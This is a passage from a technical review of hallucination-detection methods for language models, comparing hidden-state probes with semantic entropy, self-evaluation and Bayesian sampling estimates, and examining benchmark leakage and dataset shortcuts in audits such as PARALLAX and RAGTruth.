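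The same study also found a case where surface features can't explain a probe's success. A model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, and wrong answers looked no different from right ones. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a score taken from the model's output (0.5 is chance). On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe's score fell to 0.58. Hidden states can therefore contain more information about correctness than the wording does, but only where the model has worked out part of the answer.

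### False relations between real entities

Some false statements contain no fabricated entities. For example, a response might say that a treaty was "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator are both real, but the word "never" or the reason given may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues call these relational errors and identify them as the main limitation of their approach.

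Errors are hardest to label when they don't lie in any single detail. A wrong birthplace is easier, even if the town exists, because the label can go on the town's name. In the harder cases, Claude sometimes marked a whole clause, despite instructions to extract the shortest possible span. Half of the spans in one test set had five tokens or fewer, but a tenth had 13 or more, and the longest often contained relational errors. The probes therefore had some training on such errors. But since one high-scoring token is enough to flag a span, a flag on a long clause doesn't show which part of it is wrong.

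The reported recall is weak evidence of how many relational errors the probes miss. It counts only the spans that Claude extracted, and Claude searched for names, dates, quantities and citations. If Claude missed a false causal claim about two real people, that claim would not count as a miss for the probe. The test with planted errors is only a partial check, because the researchers' examples of those errors were wrong dates, misattributed quotes and wrong numbers, which are easier to locate in a few words than relational errors are.

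## Accuracy and cost beside repeated sampling and self-evaluation

A probe needs labeled data and access to hidden states, so it is only worth building if it beats detectors that need neither. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with three scores based on the model's uncertainty, using the same items. In their study, as in most of those below, a hallucination is an answer or detail that is factually false.

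Two of the three scores use probabilities that the model already computes when generating text. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.25 scores 4. The third score, semantic entropy, requires ten more samples, which GPT-4.1 groups by meaning. The table gives AUROC for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

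| Test set and model | Token entropy | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 8B | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| LongFact, 70B | 0.712 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench, 8B | 0.665 | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
| HealthBench, 70B | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
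| MATH, 8B | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

On long text (the first four rows), the linear probe outscored the next-best method by 0.09 to 0.23. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact with the 70B model, it caught 65% of fabricated entities, compared with 39% for semantic entropy and 30% for token entropy. If one entity in five were fabricated, 62% of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with 49% for semantic entropy.

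The results on trivia and mathematics are closer. With the 8B model, token entropy, which needs no training, beat the linear probe on trivia and caught 86% of wrong answers, compared with 76% for the probe. Semantic entropy was slightly ahead of the linear probe on mathematics. The LoRA probe had the highest AUROC on all four test sets with both models.

Token entropy's score on trivia fell from 0.938 with the smaller model to 0.842 with the larger one. Larger models may be more confident in their mistakes, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

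The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they trained on about 25,000 labeled examples, while the uncertainty scores used no training data. On long text, Claude labeled both the training and the test responses, so a probe could learn Claude's labeling habits, such as marking true but obscure details as unsupported, and an uncertainty score could not. On trivia and mathematics, where the labels come from known answers, the linear probe's margin over the best other score ranged from −0.02 to 0.11. That fits the idea that some of the probes' lead on long text comes from learning Claude's habits, but uncertainty scores may also work better when there is only one answer to check.

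All the detectors were also given the start and end of each entity, which Claude had already marked. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a pilot experiment without this help, which scored whole claims in Llama-3-8B's responses to 200 LongFact prompts. Neither output probability nor entropy predicted a claim's correctness better than guessing. A model can word a whole claim in many ways, and uncertainty about the wording can hide uncertainty about the fact.

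### Sampling in the middle of a sentence

Semantic entropy was designed for answers to questions, so Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it to long text. To score an entity, they cut the response off just before it and had the model write ten continuations, each up to twice the entity's length. They then grouped the continuations by meaning and computed the entropy as usual.

This version can assign high entropy even when every sampled answer is correct. Suppose a model is continuing a biography from "Marie Curie was born in". The continuations "Warsaw", "Poland", "the Russian Empire", "1867" and "November 1867" are all true, but no two of them mean the same thing. If each appeared twice in ten samples, the entropy would be 1.61 nats, the same as if the samples were split evenly among five conflicting birthplaces.

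A wrong answer can also have low entropy if it follows from an earlier mistake in the response. For example, if the response gives Curie's birth year as 1869, all ten continuations of "In 1889, at the age of" may give her age as 20, so the entropy is 0 even though the age is wrong.

This adaptation therefore partly explains semantic entropy's weak results. On LongFact++, semantic entropy scored below token entropy and perplexity, which take less compute, with both models (for the 70B model, 0.676 against 0.739 and 0.731). But the adaptation can't fully explain the results, because semantic entropy also scored below token entropy on trivia, where the model answers a complete question. Another likely reason is that semantic entropy's main advantage is ignoring differences in wording, and scoring only the answer's tokens already removes many of those differences.

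A fairer version would test one fact at a time. Kossen and colleagues mention earlier methods that split a paragraph into separate facts and check the model's uncertainty about each. For example, a system could turn the sentence about Curie into "In which city was Marie Curie born?" and sample answers to that. Obeso and colleagues did not test such a method, so 0.714 is the result for only one way of sampling, and other ways might score higher.

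*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han et al., 2025), another comparison on long text, finds a smaller accuracy advantage for probes. It reports that, on models with up to 405 billion parameters, probes performed about as well as methods that take many samples while using up to 100 times fewer operations. This evidence supports probes more for saving computation than for accuracy.

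### Trivia questions with mixed results removed

The trivia scores in the table are probably too high for every detector, because Obeso and colleagues dropped the questions that are hardest to classify, those the model got right only some of the time.

The filter keeps only questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, which helps both sampling and probes. When the model always answers correctly, its ten samples have nearly the same meaning, so correct answers rarely get a high entropy score. Most of the detection errors that remain for sampling are wrong answers that the model repeats. A probe can do well on the filtered questions by recognizing which ones are hard, without judging the particular answer.

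Results without such a filter are lower. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.73, 0.78 and 0.69 on three models for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with five samples per question, compared with the 0.91 and 0.81 that Obeso and colleagues found with ten samples. For linear probes, Orgad and colleagues found 0.85 and 0.83 on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with Obeso's 0.92 for an 8B model. The models and sample sizes differ, so the filter may not account for the whole drop, but there is no sign that it helped only one kind of detector.

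### Where sampling beats probes

Kossen and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tested probes on question sets not used in training. Three methods, each requiring ten more generations, did better than both their entropy probes and their accuracy probes. These were semantic entropy itself; naive entropy, which uses the average log probability of the sampled answers without grouping them by meaning; and P(True), which prompts the model to evaluate its own answer.

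The sampling methods have an advantage in this test because they depend little or not at all on data from a particular task. Semantic entropy and naive entropy use no training data. P(True) needs a few worked examples in its prompt, but its accuracy usually didn't depend on which task the examples came from.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Obeso's probes trained on a large and varied set of examples that included trivia, while Kossen's trained on a few thousand examples from a small number of question sets. Obeso's mathematics test is the closest to Kossen's setup, because the probes had not trained on anything similar and each solution ends in a single answer, which suits sampling. In that test, semantic entropy and the linear probe were nearly tied on the 8B model, and the probe scored 0.07 higher on the 70B model.

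A probe is the better choice when its training data resembles the text it will check, and sampling is safer when nobody knows what users will ask. Kossen and colleagues expect that more training data would narrow the gap between the two methods.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Self-evaluation needs no hidden states and few or no extra samples, so it would be the easiest method to use if it worked well. Obeso and colleagues quoted one sentence from each model's own response back to it and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the sentence contained a hallucination. They used only sentences in which Claude had marked every entity as supported or every entity as hallucinated, and balanced the two groups.

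The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but fell to between 0.58 and 0.68 on long text, where the 70B model did substantially better than the 8B model. These figures are for whole sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with the entity scores in the table. The researchers chose sentences because asking about single entities worked even less well and a user wouldn't know in advance which entities to ask about.

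A poor prompt is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers tried many prompts and reported the best. They also fine-tuned the models to answer the question correctly, using the same kind of labels as for the probes, but this improved the scores only slightly. Since the fine-tuning gave self-evaluation the training that the other methods compared with the probes lacked, the small gain suggests that labels alone don't explain the probes' lead. It also suggests that it matters whether the training signal applies to individual tokens or to one word at the end of a conversation.

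The test was limited, however, because the Llama models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. A model that reasons first might do better, since it could compare the dates in a biography or recall related facts. Obeso and colleagues suggest that adding written reasoning to the fine-tuning data could help.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is true. The version Kossen and colleagues tested also depends on sampling. Its prompt contains several solved examples, each with a question, the model's main answer, a set of more varied sampled answers, and a grade. The examples teach the model that an answer is less likely to be right when the samples disagree.

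P(True) is much less reliable across models than the results of Kossen and colleagues suggest. Ciosek and colleagues tested it on four sets of short questions. Its AUROC was 0.44 to 0.47 with Llama-2-7B (slightly worse than guessing), 0.41 to 0.71 with Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.65 to 0.84 with Mistral-Small-24B. The largest model did best, as Obeso and colleagues also found for self-evaluation. But Kossen and colleagues also used Llama-2-7B, so model size doesn't explain their better P(True) results. The wording of the prompt or the choice of examples may matter a great deal.

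A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure." Kossen and colleagues mention research on training models to make such statements match their accuracy, but they did not compare stated confidence with probes, and neither did Obeso and colleagues or Ciosek and colleagues.

### The cost of scoring an answer

Each hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each entry, or about 16,000 operations per token. The model does about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token, so the probe adds about one part in 8.5 million to the computation.

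Larger probes are also fast. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, timed five small networks that detect hallucinations, defined as answers by Llama-2-7B that the supplied passage does not support. Writing and scoring an answer took about 4.3 seconds in total. Scoring took between 1.6 and 6.7 milliseconds of that, less than 0.2% even for the slowest network.

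Semantic entropy adds ten generations and up to 90 entailment checks, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair is checked in both directions. Kossen and colleagues used a shortcut that compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. This takes nine comparisons, or 18 checks, if all ten answers agree, but it can still take 90 checks if they all differ.

The usual estimate that sampling takes five to ten times as much compute as a single answer covers only generating the answers. For a five-token trivia answer, ten samples add only 50 tokens, and comparing them may take more compute than generating them. Kossen and colleagues limited the compute for comparisons by using a small entailment model for short answers, while Obeso and colleagues used GPT-4.1.

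Both methods need more computation for long text. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, 40 sentences and 50 entities of five tokens each. Obeso's version of semantic entropy would generate up to ten continuations of ten tokens for each entity, for a total of up to 5,000 tokens and 4,500 one-way checks. Self-evaluation would require 40 questions, one per sentence. At about 45 tokens per question, including the quoted sentence, the model would read about 1,800 more tokens, provided it could keep the conversation in memory instead of rereading it each time. The table lists these estimates with the LongFact results for the 70B model.

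| Detector | Extra tokens for the 70B model | Other work | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0 | Almost none | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0 | 16 million operations | 0.867 |
| LoRA probe in a second pass | 1,000 | Small added matrices | 0.905 |
| Self-evaluation of every sentence | About 1,800 | None | 0.58–0.68 (both models, whole sentences) |
| Semantic entropy of every entity | Up to 5,000 | 4,500 entailment checks | 0.714 |

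The linear probe uses 16 million operations, about one ten-thousandth of what the model uses for a single token. The LoRA probe's second pass is faster than its token count suggests because a model can process finished text in parallel but must generate new text one token at a time.

The detectors also differ in when they can produce a score. A linear probe can score an entity as the model writes it. Repeated sampling has to pause the response or wait until it is finished, and self-evaluation needs at least a complete sentence.

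### Getting more from fewer samples

Ciosek and colleagues, who work at Spotify, reduced the cost of semantic entropy by estimating it more carefully. The ordinary method treats the samples as if they showed the model's full range of answers, so two matching answers give an entropy of 0. The new method is Bayesian. It starts with a broad belief about how likely each meaning is, updates that belief with every sample, and averages the entropy over all the possibilities that remain. In its basic form, the estimate is

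H = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ [(c + α) / (N + Kα)] × ψ(c + α + 1)

The sum runs over the K possible meanings. Here c is the number of samples with a given meaning, N is the total number of samples, α sets the strength of the starting belief, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

With two possible meanings and α = 1, two matching answers give an entropy estimate of 0.46 nats instead of 0, because the model might still give the other meaning in further samples. Two different answers give 0.58 instead of 0.69, because two samples are weak evidence that the model gives both meanings equally often.

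The full method also uses the probability of each sampled answer. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05. If there are only two possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.20 nats. The method can therefore give a useful estimate from a single sample, without comparing meanings.

In practice, nobody knows how many meanings are possible, so Ciosek and colleagues inferred the likely range from 200 training questions for each model and dataset, which didn't require graded answers. They also kept sampling until the estimate was precise enough, so easy questions used fewer samples than hard ones.

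On average, the method needed 41% fewer samples than ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. It saves an even larger share of the comparisons, since going from ten samples to six cuts the pairs from 45 to 15 and the maximum number of one-way checks from 90 to 30.

The next table shows results with a fixed number of samples on TriviaQA and on SVAMP, a set of short mathematics word problems.

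| Task and model | P(True) | Ordinary, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Ordinary, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.436 | 0.670 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.647 | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| SVAMP, Llama-2-7B | 0.469 | 0.748 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.871 |
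| SVAMP, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.414 | 0.761 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| SVAMP, Mistral-Small-24B | 0.843 | 0.793 | 0.876 | 0.866 | 0.880 |

In all six rows, the Bayesian estimate from two samples came within 0.015 of the ordinary estimate from five, or beat it. On the other two question sets, it trailed the ordinary five-sample estimate by up to 0.06. The Bayesian method helps most when samples are scarce, and its advantage was small on most tasks when both methods used five samples.

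A simpler score, the log probability of a single answer, reached only 0.58 to 0.70 across the four question sets. Obeso and colleagues found much higher values for token entropy on trivia, perhaps because they removed questions with mixed results and scored only the answer's own tokens.

Ciosek and colleagues did not compare their method with probes. Even with two samples, their method takes far more compute than a linear probe, but it needs no graded answers or hidden states. They note that the two approaches could work together. For example, better estimates from fewer samples would reduce the compute needed to label training data for a semantic entropy probe.

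### Labels, storage and retraining

A probe's main costs come before anyone uses it. Labeling costs $0.70 per long response, which is likely to add up to far more than the cost of training. Obeso and colleagues trained the LoRA probe for the 8B model in less than two hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. Claude took about 45 seconds to label each response, though it could label many at once.

Whether $1,400 for 2,000 labeled responses is expensive depends on how much text the probe will check. It comes to 0.14 cents per checked response if the probe checks a million responses, but 14 cents if it checks 10,000. Someone with only 2,000 responses to check could have Claude fact-check all of them for the same money, without a probe.

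Direct fact-checking also has the advantage of finding evidence for each claim. Claude's results on planted errors look similar to the LoRA probe's on LongFact, but this doesn't show that a probe checks facts as well as Claude does with a web search. The results come from different text, and the probe's recall measures agreement with Claude's labels.

Labels can be much cheaper for other tasks. To label answers to questions about a supplied passage, Salehmohamed and colleagues had an open model with 7 billion parameters judge whether the passage supported each answer. Training a semantic entropy probe on 2,000 questions requires 20,000 sampled answers, as many as computing semantic entropy directly for 2,000 users' questions. Once trained, the probe needs no more samples.

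Storage can become a problem for probes that read many layers. Salehmohamed and colleagues saved the hidden states from all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens per answer, which took about 25 megabytes. At that size, 15,000 answers would take about 375 gigabytes. A linear probe that reads one token from one layer needs about 8 kilobytes per answer.

A team has to retrain the probe for each new version of the language model, because the hidden states change. It may not have to pay for new labels, since Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could learn almost as well from another model's labeled responses as from its own model's. Sampling and self-evaluation need no retraining, but a team still has to check their thresholds, because a new model may give more or less varied answers.

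Sampling and self-evaluation also work with models available only through an API, which usually doesn't provide hidden states. A probe on an open model can still check such a model's text, but this requires also running the open model on every response.

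## Audits of benchmarks and tests on unfamiliar data

A probe can score well on a benchmark by detecting hallucinations or by detecting something that correlates with the labels, such as the length of an answer or which model wrote it. In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu of Virginia Tech tried to separate the two. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested the best probes and one sampling method with eleven other models on two of the datasets.

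### A control that only compares words

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one in four of the datasets: HaluEval (general questions), MedHallu (medicine), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. A probe could therefore score well by comparing pieces of text, without detecting whether the answer was true.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured how well this shortcut works on its own by building a control that never uses the language model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and measures how closely the list matches the one for the reference answer. Identical answers score 1, and answers with no words in common score 0. If the reference is "New York City", the wrong answer "Albany, New York" shares two of its three words and would score 0.67 with all words weighted equally. The control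 had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They discount any detector whose AUROC is not at least 0.05 higher than the control's.

The control's score of 0.98 is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems, because the control has access to the reference answers. A correct answer copied from the reference will always match it, whether or not the prompt contains the reference. Better evidence comes from a second run on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers and one probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since a model's own mistakes are usually harder to detect than planted ones.

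The leak also depends on how researchers build the prompt. *Lynx* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark HaluBench, reuses HaluEval's questions but shows only one answer at a time. Sharma and colleagues had models write their own answers to TruthfulQA. The audit therefore discredits only those results on these datasets that came from prompts containing both answers.

### What survived

The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for some of the methods. Here, DRIFT is a new probe by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, unrelated to Bhatnagar's detector of the same name. It averages the hidden states of the response at each of four upper layers and fits a logistic regression to the differences between layers. SelfCheckGPT generates ten more answers and checks whether they contradict the original.

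| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Word-comparison control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

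Hussain and Kantarcioglu's table does not fully match their conclusions. They conclude that only supervised probes on upper layers work reliably, that methods trained without labels are near chance, and that nothing works on RAGTruth, where they report scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method. But the RAGTruth scores in the table include 0.78 for a probe on how much the hidden states vary across samples, and 0.39 for another method. On HaluBench, the control scores about 0.50 in the text but 0.77 in the table, and several methods trained without labels reach 0.67. Using the table's figure for the control, the probes' lead over it on HaluBench is about 0.14, rather than the 0.41 implied by the text.

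The audit also uses a logistic regression on the last token at one layer for SAPLMA, instead of Azaria and Mitchell's network. The average of 0.88 on HaluBench across twelve models is therefore a result for a linear probe. On TruthfulQA, this probe averaged 0.71, barely above the control's 0.69.

The audit's semantic entropy probe, a small network on averaged hidden states, differs from the design that Kossen and colleagues tested. Testing it on TruthfulQA creates a more basic problem. The audit used 817 correct and 817 hallucinated answers to the same questions, but semantic entropy is a property of the question. A perfect prediction of it would be the same for both answers, giving an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A score of 0.54 on this test therefore does not show how well the original method detects a model's own errors.

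### Who wrote the answers

The papers that introduced HaluBench and RAGTruth describe these datasets differently from *PARALLAX*, which describes them as datasets in which the model responds freely. Free responses would make them tests of a model's own hallucinations.

HaluBench has about 15,000 items, each with a question, a source passage and an answer. An answer counts as hallucinated if the passage doesn't support it. For four of the six collections, *Lynx* used reference answers as the faithful examples and had GPT-4o "subtly" change others to make them wrong. Another 10,000 items come from HaluEval, and ChatGPT wrote their hallucinated answers (*HaluEval*, 2023). The rest come from RAGTruth. None of the twelve audited models wrote any of these answers.

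A probe trained on HaluBench could thus learn to tell answers edited by GPT-4o or invented by ChatGPT from reference answers by their style. In the audit, DRIFT came close to its best HaluBench score with only 20 labeled examples, although the questions range from company accounts to football and medicine. The difference it learned so quickly may be an obvious one, such as style.

Two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, the dataset on which the control reached 0.98. If the audit sampled its 500 HaluBench items in proportion to their sources, most of them came from HaluEval.

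The audit may also understate how well the alternatives to probes work. When *Lynx* asked Llama-3-70B to judge whether the passage supported each answer and to give its reasoning, the model was right about 80% of the time. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80 on balanced data, well above the 0.60 that P(True) reached on a newer model of the same size. The samples differ, but written reasoning probably accounts for some of the gap.

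*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains natural responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarized news. Two people marked the unsupported spans in each of nearly 18,000 responses, and agreed 92% of the time on whether a response contained any. Details that are true but absent from the source count as hallucinations. The audit probed none of these six models, so its RAGTruth scores measure how well probes on one model detect errors in another model's text.

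### Two opposite results on RAGTruth

In the same month, *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) reported success on the dataset that *PARALLAX* calls unsolved. Its proxy-model detector feeds finished text to a separate open model and reads that model's activations. Singh, Paudel and Roy tried seven such models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The best AUROC for each was between 0.81 and 0.84, compared with the 0.73 to 0.75 they quote for ReDeEP, which needs access to the model that wrote the text.

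The difference in the amount of data may explain the conflicting results. The use of a separate reader can't, because *PARALLAX* in effect used one too. Singh and colleagues trained on 10,563 RAGTruth responses and tested on about 2,260, while the audit trained on 400 and tested on 100. With about 31 test responses in one class and 69 in the other, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. Nearly every RAGTruth score in the audit falls within that range, though a detector whose true score was 0.8 would be very unlikely to score 0.47.

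The two studies also use different inputs. RAGTruth responses average about 130 words, and a hallucinated one contains about two marked spans. DRIFT averages the hidden states over the whole response, which weakens the signal from a single wrong date among a hundred correct words. Singh and colleagues instead measure how much each attention head attends to the source, and record the lowest value for any token in the answer. They also include the answer's length relative to the source, its word overlap with the source, and the score from an existing hallucination detector made by Vectara. A high score for this combination is not evidence that hidden states alone would be enough.

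They report that attention measurements account for over 88% of their random forest's "feature importance", a measure of how much the classifier relies on each input. That is slightly less than these measurements' share of the inputs, which is about 95% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reader.

RAGTruth itself also contains a shortcut, visible in the counts that Niu and colleagues published. The table gives the share of responses that contain a hallucination.

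| Writer | Questions | Descriptions from data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32% | 84% | 22% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 93% | 65% |

A detector that identified only the task, and scored every response with that task's hallucination rate, would have an AUROC of 0.68 on the full dataset. A detector that identified both the task and the writer would reach 0.84 without checking any claims against their sources. That is as high as the best result of Singh and colleagues.

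This doesn't prove that their detector works this way. They tried to rule out an effect of the writer, but their comparison can't settle the question because their copy of the data didn't label which of the six writers produced each response. They instead divided the test set into six artificial groups of 377 responses and reported each group's AUROC as if it belonged to one writer. All six were between 0.80 and 0.85.

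The training setup also makes it unlikely that the detectors carefully checked claims against the sources. Each source was cut to 1,200 characters in training, which is shorter than the average RAGTruth source and about a third of a typical news article in the set, so a detector often couldn't have seen the sentence that supported a claim. The readers also scored similarly, with the 0.5-billion-parameter model only about 0.01 behind the best, which would also make sense if much of the task were recognizing a type of text.

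*PARALLAX* may have accidentally removed part of this shortcut. It describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, and the smaller class makes up 31% of the sample. That share matches the hallucination rates for those two tasks, so the sample probably left out the descriptions written from data, where hallucinations are most common.

Neither result shows whether probes can find unsupported claims in RAGTruth. A fair test would train probes on thousands of responses and compute the AUROC separately for each combination of task and writer. The tests by CH-Wang and colleagues on summaries and restaurant descriptions came close to this, because one model wrote all the natural responses. In those tests, the probes clearly beat guessing.

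### Labels that reward short answers

Grading can also introduce shortcuts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice of labeling a short answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and is labeled hallucinated. A detector that flags answers only because they are long would be counted as correct for flagging this one.

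The study regraded answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using GPT-4o-mini to grade by meaning instead of counting words. With Mistral on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% (the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score). Semantic entropy changed less. Its average AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 with Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 with Llama. Simple measures based on answer length did about as well as semantic entropy, or better.

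Three people also judged 200 answers by hand. Only 40% of the answers that word overlap had marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini had marked wrong. The researchers chose answers on which word overlap and GPT-4o-mini often disagreed, so word overlap would do better on an ordinary sample.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested no trained probes, but they are more vulnerable to this problem because they learn from the bad labels. Accuracy probes trained on labels from word overlap may have learned partly to detect answer length. The risk is lower where all answers have the same format. When the prompt included five example answers, which lead the model to answer briefly, the gap between the two ways of grading shrank for most methods.

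### Changing the dataset, the prompt and the source

A probe that has learned a shortcut should fail on data without that shortcut. *PARALLAX* trained DRIFT on each of its six datasets and tested it on the other five. Only two of the thirty results were above 0.60. The best, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. *PARALLAX* attributes this result to the two datasets having the same format, but elsewhere puts them in opposite groups. A simpler explanation is that a large share of HaluBench's items come from HaluEval.

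Some probes did worse than chance. The probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, and those trained on the medical and legal questions scored 0.327 and 0.346. These three had apparently learned a feature, perhaps the length or style of an answer, that goes with hallucinations in one dataset and with sound answers in another.

In the transfer test, probes trained and tested on the same dataset score lower than in the main results (0.804 instead of 0.91 on HaluBench), so the two sets of probes were probably trained differently. The broad pattern of transfer still agrees with what Orgad and colleagues found for probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct.

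Longer sources alone can make a detector less reliable. Singh and colleagues tested their readers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking tasks that they had kept out of training. Balanced accuracy was between 67% and 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck-FT5, a model built to check claims against documents. Sources in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000 characters, while the detector had trained on sources cut to 1,200. Depending on the reader, between six and nine of the detector's signals reversed direction, including word overlap. The researchers expect that training on longer sources would close most of the gap, but they haven't yet shown this.

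Changing the prompt affects some detectors more than others. In *The Illusion of Progress*, adding the five example answers to the prompt raised the average AUROC of one entropy score from 0.617 to 0.759 with Llama, but raised that of semantic entropy only from 0.760 to 0.773. The persona experiments by Ghosh are a harsher test of how wording affects trained probes, whose readings shifted with the character the model was told to play.

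*PARALLAX* used separate probes for each of its twelve models. The similar scores on HaluBench therefore show that the method for training probes carries over to a new model, but they don't show that a probe trained on one model works on another. All of the datasets in *PARALLAX* were in English.

### Familiar associations

The most direct challenge to the idea that probes detect truth comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject. Recall usually produces a correct answer, so a probe that detects recall appears to detect truth. But a model that incorrectly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is also recalling an association, because "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in text.

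To test this, they had two models complete 12,293 short factual statements about people, places and other subjects. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

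Inside the model, associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers. In both cases, the middle layers moved a lot of information from the subject's name to the last token, so that token's hidden state differed between subjects. When the model had little to recall, these layers moved less information, and the last token's hidden states stayed similar across subjects. A probe can learn to recognize this cluster of similar states.

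The researchers trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each with 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives AUROC.

| What the detector uses | Llama-3-8B, associated | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
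| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a measure that involves no model, separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers almost as well as the probes did (last row). Much of a probe's performance on these errors could therefore come from detecting that the subject is obscure.

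The gap between the two kinds of error comes partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted them. They used an internal measurement to group together the errors that most resembled correct recall, so those errors were bound to be harder to detect from the model's internals. The probes also read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written its answer. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work best on the answer itself, so a probe that read the answer, such as "Chicago", might do better.

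Two results suggest that hidden states contain more than a sign of recall. The probe for associated hallucinations scored 0.69 with Llama, whereas a probe that detected only recall would score about 0.5. The detectors that Sharma and colleagues tested also distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which a measure of the question's familiarity could not do.

How much this limits a probe in practice depends on what users ask. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but about 29% for the most popular subjects, because the model more often had information about them to recall. A probe that performs well on questions about obscure people will miss a larger share of the errors on questions about famous people, which are probably closer to what most users ask.

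## Acting on the probe's score: abstaining, steering and training

A system can act on a probe's score by stopping the answer, changing the hidden states while the model writes, or using the score as a training reward. Experiments with these methods also test whether the signal a probe detects helps cause errors or only accompanies them. Below, "hallucination" means a false statement about the world.

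### Stopping an answer partway

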